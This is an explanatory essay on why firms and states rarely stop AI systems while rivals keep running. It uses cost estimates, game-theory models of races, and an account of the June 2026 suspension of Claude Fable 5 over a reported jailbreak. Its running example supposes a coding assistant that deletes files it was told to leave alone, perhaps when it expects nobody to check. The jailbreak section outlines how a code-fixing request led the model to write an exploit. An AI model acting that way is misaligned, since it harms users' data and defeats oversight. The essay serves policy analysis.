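# Why firms and states do not switch off AI systems while their rivals keep running

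## What stopping an AI system costs when rivals keep theirs running

A company or government may have reason to switch off an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is faulty or acts in ways its operators never intended. It loses something by doing so in any case, but it loses more when competitors keep similar systems running, because it can lose customers, technical progress or military advantage to them. This loss to rivals, called the *competitive penalty*, is one reason an operator might keep running a system it suspects is dangerous.

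Suppose a firm sells a coding assistant built on its best model, and its engineers find logs in which the model seems to have deleted files it was told to leave alone. They cannot yet tell whether the cause was a bug in the surrounding software or something the model does when it predicts that nobody will check. A rival sells a model that does nearly the same work at nearly the same price, so if the firm withdraws its own, many customers could switch within a day. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the firm will have lost those customers for nothing. Even if it is right, the withdrawal removes one dangerous system from a market that still offers others, and the rival's model may have the same fault.

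### Shutdowns, pauses and who orders them

The firm can withdraw the deployed model so that nobody can use it, which is a *shutdown*. In a *partial shutdown*, it removes one function, such as permission to edit files, and leaves the rest running. In a *pause*, it keeps deployed systems running but halts training (the long computation that produces a new model), testing or release. People often use these terms interchangeably, but they cause different losses. A shutdown interrupts *inference*, the running of a trained model to produce answers and actions, which is what customers pay for. A pause delays the next model without interrupting current sales.

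The two kinds of loss overlap because the developers of *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Still, a complete shutdown would slow the firm's research, because its own engineers would lose the model too. The firm could keep the model for internal use only, but that would make little sense if the worry is that the model acts against instructions, since it would still be running on the engineers' own machines.

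An order to stop an AI system can come from a firm's management, a government or, for weapons and intelligence systems, a military command. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted, it did not define. An order to one firm exposes it to the same losses as a *unilateral* stop, in which a firm chooses to stop while its rivals continue. An order to every firm in a country stops domestic rivals too, but foreign rivals can keep running their systems. No order can completely stop the use of an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published its parameters, because anyone may hold a copy and nobody can recall them all.

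### What a firm or a state loses

Lost revenue is the easiest cost to count. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (current income scaled up to a year) above $65 billion, so switching everything off would lose the company about $1.25 billion a week. Withdrawing a single model would cost less, since some customers would switch to the firm's older ones. The revenue loss would stop growing once service resumed. During the shutdown, the firm would still have many of its usual expenses. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. A firm could use idle chips for training or for testing the suspect model, but it would probably still be paying for them.

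A shutdown does longer-lasting damage if customers leave for good. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list switching costs among the advantages of reaching a market first, because customers who have built their work around one supplier find it expensive to move. These costs keep customers from leaving for a while during a shutdown. Once they have moved to a rival, the firm that stopped has to give them a reason to pay those costs again.

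A pause mostly threatens a firm's technical lead. A firm that halts training for two months resumes two months behind where it would have been. It may also lose its place in the queue for scarce hardware and researchers, two more of the first-mover advantages that Askell and colleagues describe. But they note that a firm that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some economists argue these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount. How much a pause matters also depends on whether the race has an end. If development goes on indefinitely, a firm can make up lost months. If AI systems become able to design their own successors, which Anthropic thinks possible but not inevitable, a small lead at that point could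 grow into a large one.

A state that stops an AI system loses military or intelligence advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations relayed reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. An agency that switched off an AI system used for such operations for a month would regain the capability at restart, but not the intelligence it had failed to collect, and an adversary that knew about the gap could exploit it.

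### How close the rivals are

All of these losses grow as the rival's product gets closer. If the next-best model were two years behind, most customers would sit out a week's interruption, and a two-month pause would leave the lead almost intact. The real distances are much shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 stands at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, Epoch AI finds, or about 1.2 points a month. That rate gives a rough way of turning a gap in points into a gap in time. These are the best models of six developers at the end of July 2026:

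| Developer and model | ECI score | Points behind the top | Rough lag at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 8.2 | 7.0 months |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 months |

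The top two models are too close to rank. Their margins of error overlap almost completely, and another edition of Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) also reports a close field, with the top three models on a separate index in July 2026 coming from three different developers and lying within three points of each other. Users show little preference between the leading models. Stanford HAI (2026) collected ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between competing models' answers, and found Anthropic at 1,503 and fourth-placed OpenAI at 1,481 in March. On the usual reading of such ratings, that 22-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer only about 53 times in 100. Stanford HAI adds that competition is shifting toward cost, reliability and specialised performance, and customers cannot rely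 on a supplier that has switched its model off.

Open-weight models matter here because they would remain available as substitutes even if companies coordinated a stop. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months in the October 2026 figures on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. (At the frontier's average rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months, not four. The frontier rose faster than that in early 2026, so the lags in the table are probably a bit too long.) Cloutier and colleagues think the best open models can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that a good share of customers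 would accept a four-month lag.

For a government considering a national stop, the relevant gap is between its country's models and those of rival countries. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The leading AI model changes more often than the leading company. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has lasted much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. But that count includes every time a developer overtook its own model and so kept the lead. Epoch's list shows 13 successive leading models between September 2024 and June 2026, but the lead passed from one company to another only five times. OpenAI held first place for three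 stretches of roughly six or seven months each, while Google's two turns lasted 16 and 23 days.

A firm that fears losing its lead can take some comfort from companies that have regained theirs. Google returned to first place within about seven months of losing it, and OpenAI took under a month both times. But both companies were still training when they lost first place, so their recoveries show that a company can survive being overtaken and provide much less evidence about how one would recover after stopping.

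### A six-week stop against a three-week lead

Suppose firm A leads firm B by 0.8 points, or about three weeks, and both improve at the same rate. If A pauses all training for six weeks, its lead shrinks by six weeks, so it restarts three weeks behind. If A had started four months ahead, it would still be 11 weeks ahead after the same pause. If A can recover a third of the lost time by learning from what B releases, the six-week pause sets it back only four weeks, and a three-week lead becomes a one-week deficit.

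Now suppose that A withdraws its best model for six weeks and keeps training. Its research lead stays at about three weeks, minus any time its engineers lose by working without the model. But if its previous model scores five points lower, the best model A can sell is 4.2 points below B's, or more than three and a half months behind. If A had a four-month lead, its old model would roughly match B's best, and customers would have little reason to switch.

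The same example can be worked out in dollars, using invented shares. Suppose A earns $65 billion a year, half of it from the withdrawn model, and none of that model's customers accept the older one. A six-week shutdown then costs A about $3.75 billion. If a tenth of the withdrawn model's business never returns, A loses another $3.25 billion a year, and after about 14 months that loss exceeds the cost of the shutdown itself.

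### The argument against stopping alone, and a reply

Askell and colleagues describe AI companies as facing a collective action problem. The companies "would be better off if they could all cooperate with one another," yet each expects to do better for itself by refusing. One company spends less on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut back too. They end up in about the same order as before, with riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from being early but do not generally race like this. The paper suggests that the most plausible reason is that regulation and liability make them pay for more of the harm they cause. An AI developer may pay for little of the harm its model does to people who are not its customers, but it directly bears the losses from stopping.

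*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* is about care during development, so its argument has to be extended to cover shutdowns, which are more visible. Rivals may never learn that a company skimped on testing, but they and the company's customers learn of a shutdown within hours. The paper lists *Low Exposure* among the conditions that make cooperation easier, meaning that a company does not lose much if it cooperates and the others do not. A company that shuts down its system alone is exposed to the competitive penalty, and that exposure is high when rivals are three weeks apart.

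Anthropic makes a version of this argument about pausing frontier development. It writes that one developer could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it thinks is missing, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." It adds that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, accepts the argument but points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than the rest and so conclude that it should carry on. He also recalls the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked for a six-month pause in training, which no developer carried out.

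Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, although it also says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Many employees of AI companies share the view. By summer 2026, more than 1,200 of them had signed a petition that blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the inability of any one company to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But the argument is strongest for long pauses in training. It is a much weaker reason to keep a suspect model on sale for another week, because the firm can keep training while the model is off sale.

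Advocates of a unilateral stop usually reply that stopping alone also changes what other people do. Trust between developers is another condition on Askell and colleagues' list, and a firm that gives up revenue shows its rivals something about its intentions that it could not show with a press statement. Advocates add that governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed its main business because it feared its own product. This seems plausible for a market leader but less so for a company already falling behind, because outsiders could easily take its announcement for an excuse. Another worry is that the firm most willing to stop is the most careful one, and that its safety research would shrink along with its income.

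The value of the reply probably depends on how soon it comes. In the example above, if B stops two weeks after A and both resume together, A has lost two weeks of its three-week lead but is still in front. If B takes more than three weeks to follow, A loses first place before its example has led B to stop.

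## Three games that model the decision to stop

A firm's loss from stopping its AI system depends on whether its rival stops too, and the rival faces the same choice. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe this problem with two actors and five numbers. Depending on those numbers, two firms that both fear a catastrophe may keep running their systems whatever the other does, stop if each trusts the other to stop, or each wait for the other to stop first.

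### The gain test and the loss test

Suppose two firms (or two states) each decide, once and at the same time, whether to stop their AI systems or continue. If both stop, neither gains on the other and each scores 0. A firm that runs alone gains A, the business or technical lead it takes from the firm that stopped. A firm that stops alone loses L, the competitive penalty. A catastrophe costs each firm H, whichever of them caused it. Its probability is q if one firm runs and Q if both do. Each cell shows what a firm gets for its own choice:

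| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 0 | −L − qH |
| Firm continues | A − qH | −QH |

If the rival stops, the firm does better by continuing when A is larger than qH (the gain test). If the rival continues, the firm does better by continuing when −QH is greater than −L − qH, which simplifies to L being larger than (Q − q)H (the loss test). The loss test includes only the extra risk, Q − q, because the rival's system is running anyway and the firm can remove only the danger it adds.

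Now set A and L at 10 and H at 1,000, so that a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as losing the business. The firm passes the gain test if q is below 1%, and the loss test if its own system adds less than one percentage point of risk to its rival's. That leaves four combinations:

| Game | q | Q | Both stop | Continue alone | Stop alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5% | 1% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 |
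| Assurance game | 2% | 2.5% | 0 | −10 | −30 | −25 |
| Chicken | 0.5% | 3% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −30 |
| Stopping always better | 2% | 4% | 0 | −10 | −30 | −40 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each firm does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both end up at −10 when they could have had 0. Talking doesn't help, because a firm that believed its rival's promise to stop would still gain 5 by continuing. The remedy is to enforce stopping. With these numbers, any penalty above 5 for continuing makes stopping the better choice, whether or not the rival stops. Liability law could do the same by making firms pay for more of the harm they cause, since stopping also becomes the better choice once H more than doubles.

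In an *assurance game* (also called a stag hunt), each firm prefers to stop if it expects the other to stop, and to continue otherwise. Suppose a firm thinks its rival will stop with probability p. Stopping gives it −30(1 − p) on average, and continuing gives it −10p − 25(1 − p). Stopping is better when 15p > 5, or p > 1/3. This can hold even if the firm thinks its rival probably won't stop, because stopping gains it 10 if the rival stops too and loses it only 5 if the rival doesn't. The firms need mutual confidence but no penalty, because neither gains by continuing when it is confident the other will stop.

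In *Chicken*, each side wants the other to give way, and the worst result for each is that both continue. A firm's best choice is the opposite of its rival's, so assurances can backfire, because a firm that feels sure its rival will stop has a reason to continue. Each side also has a reason to appear unable to stop. The remedy is to agree beforehand on a rule for who gives way, such as the firm whose system first shows a given fault. Without a rule, the only stable pattern that treats both firms alike is for each to stop with a probability of three in four, and then both continue about one time in 16.

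With q at 2% and Q at 4%, stopping is better whatever the rival does. A firm that continues in this case either underestimates the danger or expects others to bear most of it.

Which game the firms are in depends partly on how their risks combine. If two systems fail independently, running both roughly doubles the danger, so a q of 0.5% gives a Q of about 1%, and a q of 2% gives about 4%. With independent failures and A equal to L, the result is nearly always either a prisoner's dilemma or a case where stopping is best. The assurance game appears when the risks overlap so that the second system adds little danger, perhaps because both share a flaw. Chicken requires two running systems to be more than twice as dangerous as one, which could happen if competition makes each firm less careful.

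The model leaves out what each firm earns when both continue, here called B. This omission matters more for a shutdown, which interrupts sales, than for a pause. If B is larger than QH, both firms would rather continue together than stop together. If continuing is also better for each firm whatever its rival does, the game is called *Deadlock*. In the prisoner's dilemma above, any B above 10 would make the game a Deadlock. Firms in a Deadlock have no reason to agree to stop together, because both prefer that they both continue.

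### Different beliefs, repeated choices and more players

Firms judge risk from their own tests, so they may not think they are in the same game. Suppose one firm puts q at 0.5% and Q at 1%, while its rival puts them at 2% and 2.5%. The optimistic firm continues whatever its rival does. The worried firm would prefer that both stop, but if it knows what the other believes, it continues too. If it is unsure, it will still continue when it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival sees little danger, even if it is certain that a worried rival would stop. Sharing test results might put both firms in the same game, but if the results are reassuring, that game could be the prisoner's dilemma.

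Repetition can make a joint stop stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two firms choose again every month, and each keeps its system off until the other runs one, then runs its own in every later month. A firm that breaks off gains 5 once and then gets −10 in every later month. If δ is the probability that there will be another month, the expected later losses are 10δ/(1 − δ), which outweigh the gain of 5 when δ is above one third. But it is also stable for both firms to keep running their systems forever. The threat of later losses also fails if a firm can run its system without its rival noticing, or if one month of running alone could give it a lead that ends the contest.

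The more rivals a firm has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will stop. If a single rival that keeps running does as much damage as in the assurance game above, a firm does better by stopping only if it thinks the chance that every rival will stop is above one third. With five rivals deciding independently, it must think each one is more than about 80% likely to stop. When many firms face the choice repeatedly, those willing to stop may lose ground to those that aren't.

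### What the race models assume and find

Formal work on AI races often builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit it with the first formal account of a race to the bottom in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically important thinking. Competitors choose a level of safety on a sliding scale, and they skimp because safety slows them down. They skimp more when they know more about a rival's progress or face more competitors. As Roussel and colleagues describe it, the 2016 model never gives a catastrophe more weight than winning. Under that assumption, H could not exceed A in the two-firm model above, so no probability of catastrophe short of certainty would outweigh the gain from running alone, and the assurance game would disappear.

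Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma between two states and ask whether its payoffs are right. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A state scores 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 0 if it holds back alone and 2 if both race. Only the order of these scores matters. The paper then makes two changes:

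- It lowers the score for a joint race from 2 to 1. Racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including loss of control and a preventive war, and it leaves less time for legislation and safety research.
- It lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. Advanced AI may give military dominance only to a state with a very large lead, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres before the lead gets that large.

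Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true of strict dominance, but a state in their revised table still loses nothing by racing. It scores 3 either way if its rival holds back, and racing earns it 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Any further penalty for racing alone, such as sanctions, would turn the table into an assurance game. They also suggest that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. In that case, the score for a joint race could fall below 0, and a state whose rival raced would do better to hold back.

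Their case therefore relies heavily on the claim that a state's choice changes its rival's, which a table of payoffs can't represent. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is. A state that races persuades its opponents that they must race too, and may create the contest it feared. They pointed to low government investment, researchers moving between countries and the publication of open-weight models as evidence that no race was under way in mid-2025.

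Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve two rival states' own interests. Each state either pauses or races. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, and if a racing state wins, it happens with a probability r, which the paper sets at 15%. Pausing carries no risk but makes winning less likely against a racing rival. A further number, σ, measures how loosely a state's capability determines who wins. If p is the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival when

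C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))p − 1

and will pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)p − 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1, σ = 0.1), these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between the two thresholds they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Lowering W to 0.7 or doubling σ reduces the lower threshold to about 0.8, so a joint pause becomes easier when there is less to win or when racing is a less reliable way to win.

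A large lead produces another result, called Subversion in the paper. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader fears a catastrophe and can tolerate the delay, while the laggard sees its only chance to win. This resembles the game of chicken, except that the lead determines which side gives way.

The paper shows that a joint pause can be rational, but its definition of pausing makes this easier to show. A pausing state can still win the contest, and at no risk, so a pause in the model is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a halt. The 15% figure is the paper's own estimate from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. At 5%, the lower threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Both states in the model also know C, although according to the paper, differing beliefs would probably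 change the results. As evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, the paper cites opinion polls, open letters and the founding of safety institutes, none of which measures how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Another is Dung, so the paper is not independent support for his earlier one.

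In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms deciding when to release an AI product. Each can deploy now or test first and deploy later. A safe product earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its firm a liability payment. The firm that goes first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows. The economists focus on products that would lose money on average if released untested, so the two firms together would sometimes do better to wait.

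When testing is perfect, the firms are always better off jointly if both wait, but whether they do depends on the share of the market the first mover keeps. Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, liability is 4.5 times the profit from a safe product, and the two products' risks have a correlation of 0.5. Releasing early then loses, on average, a tenth of the profit from a safe product. If the first mover keeps 75% of the market, each firm releases early whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If it keeps 60%, the two stable outcomes are that both wait or both rush. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in this case to the fear of missing out. If it keeps 55%, each firm waits whatever the other does.

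The correlation between the products' risks has two opposing effects. It makes a race more likely by raising the chance that both products turn out safe and compete later, which increases the value of going first. But when one firm's release reveals whether the other's product is safe, and testing is poor, each firm may prefer to let its rival release first. Sometimes only one firm releases early, and sometimes neither does, even though they would jointly gain from an early release. Choi and colleagues therefore find that competition can also cause too much delay.

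They model a delayed release, not the shutdown of a running system, and they assume that shutdowns are easy. In their model, everyone learns after one period of use whether a product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one without further harm. A firm with proof that its product will cost it more than it earns has little reason to keep selling it. Stopping was harder in the coding-assistant example because the engineers had only a suspicion, and each week they waited for proof was another week of possible damage.

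### An experiment with 340 participants

These models describe what rational players would do. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the study. About 44% of those analysed were from South Africa. Participants played in pairs as rival companies, and in each round both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds.

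The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe also raised the risk of a setback, which could wipe out everything a winning or tied player had earned in the race. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

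The payoffs within a single round form a Deadlock, since two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Only the accumulated risk makes joint safety worth having. A pair that always plays Safe can expect 59 units each, and a pair that always plays Unsafe can expect 68 before the setback risk, so Safe becomes better for both when the maximum risk is above 13.2%. The table gives expected totals for players who make the same choice in every round, with the share of Unsafe choices that participants actually made from the second round on:

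| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

So the 10% group was still playing a Deadlock, and the other two were playing assurance games, at least if nobody changed course during the race. But players could change course, which undermines the strategy of always playing Safe. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can win by half a step with one Unsafe round. In a nine-round race, this carries a setback risk of only 10%, even in the 90% group. In a separate model, Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies, including two that copy the rival's previous move. Always playing Safe is never stable in that model, and at 90% the only stable strategy is to start Safe and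 then copy.

The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose no more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. A 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often. The other findings came from exploratory analysis. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, and in the simpler regressions this more than doubled the odds.

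The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, leaders were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The response to a rival's last move is better supported, although it also fell just short of significance in the preregistered type of regression.

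The experiment is at best suggestive about decisions to stop AI. Players who chose the safe option kept developing at two thirds of full speed, so nobody had to stop. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a catastrophe with a real AI system could also hurt rivals that had stopped. Every participant had a competitor, so the study cannot show how carefully they would have acted without one.

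### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

People who oppose a unilateral stop often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued in 2025 that a unilateral American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the same structure in the views of those who want the United States to reach AGI first.

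Critics object that this description leaves out how bad the catastrophe would be for the winner. Running alone is worthwhile only while q is below A/H, so the worse the catastrophe, the smaller the probability needed to cancel the gain. A 10% chance is enough if losing control of AI is ten times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 100 times as bad. Anyone who accepts numbers like these should want to stop if the rival stops, which makes the game either an assurance game or one in which stopping is always best. The critics add that calling the game a prisoner's dilemma is itself harmful, because a government that believes the label has no reason to seek reassurance from its rival.

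The reply is that changing the game's name may not change what anyone does. In an assurance game, a firm keeps running its systems if it doubts that its rival will stop, just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues accept that self-interest may not be enough to make a moratorium feasible, because states may have no way to check that the other side is complying. The decision also depends on the payoffs to the people who make it. A chief executive who puts the danger at one in 10,000, or whose company would pay for little of the damage, is still in a prisoner's dilemma, however great the danger to everyone else.

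AI risks don't fit neatly into single games either. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model classed 604 of them as real strategic interactions and matched each of those to three games on average. The instructions encouraged multiple matches, so the average is probably inflated. But when two people later read 30 scenarios, each written to fit a single game, they agreed on the game in 26 of them. This suggests that people can easily recognise the games once the payoffs are clear, and that they mainly disagree about what the payoffs are.

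The two sides also tend to have different decisions in mind. The critics' argument is strongest for a long pause in developing superintelligence, where H could include human extinction and several leading developers say they take that possibility seriously. It is much weaker for the coding assistant that deleted files, where the likely harm is some damaged customer data. The firm could lose a large part of its revenue by withdrawing the product. Those payoffs look more like a prisoner's dilemma, or even a Deadlock.

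A company's statements don't show which game it is in. Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. A firm in an assurance game would say this, but a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also have a reason to, because it gains most when its rivals stop and it continues.

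## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models under a government order, at a few hours' notice, while almost every rival kept selling. Because the shutdown was ordered, it can't show whether a firm would ever choose to stop. But it is the closest thing yet to a measurement of what a firm loses to rivals by stopping, because one leading product left the market and returned about 18 days later.

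### From launch to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work.

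The US Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned clients that they might also have to block software that automatically sent requests to Fable 5, if foreign employees could use that software.

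The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A billing address does not show citizenship, and one corporate account may serve staff from a dozen countries. The order also took effect immediately, which left no time to build a check. According to aicentral's *Grounded*, by 9:59 pm requests to either model returned an error that pointed developers to Claude Opus 4.8. That model and the rest of Anthropic's range stayed on sale throughout.

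On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, at first only on Anthropic's own platforms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security weaknesses itself, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use.

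### The disputed bypass

The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Officials said a trusted partner had found one for Fable 5, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit (2026). According to *Investor and Informant* (aicentral, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the jailbreak on 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted the administration that day or the next. Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and is its main cloud provider, but it also sells competing models.

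Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

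Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial reason to find the flaw trivial. The company adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts more harmless coding work than before. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, but that statement doesn't show how serious he thought the original problem was.

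If Anthropic is right, the shutdown removed very little danger, because anyone could get the same help from models that were still on sale. The government's best defence is that it could not have known this on 12 June. A narrow bypass might have been the first sign of a wide one, and waiting for proof would have left Fable 5 running. The engineers with the suspect coding assistant had the same problem, except that they would have borne the consequences of their own caution.

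### What happened to traffic on OpenRouter

On 13 June, the day after the cut-off, Anthropic's Beijing rival Zhipu AI, which trades as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that is good at coding. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Zhipu's founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that his own model was fully open. Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher on the following Monday. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so Anthropic would probably have faced GLM-5.2 that summer anyway. The suspension brought Zhipu attention and a few weeks in which Fable 5 was not available for comparison.

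The most detailed figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. It counts usage in *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used its daily counts to work out each vendor's weekly share:

| Week in June | Fable 5 | Anthropic | GLM | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Google | All tokens |
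|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | Not yet released | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 24 trillion |
| 9–15 | On sale until the 12th | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 29 trillion |
| 16–22 | Off | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 32 trillion |
| 23–29 | Off | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 32 trillion |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points of market share, mostly to GLM. But it measures the loss from the week of Fable 5's launch, when curiosity alone would have raised Anthropic's traffic. Measured from the week before the launch, the loss is 1.5 points. Anthropic's traffic rose over that longer period, from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June to 5.6 trillion in the last. It fell by about 5% from the launch week, while the market grew.

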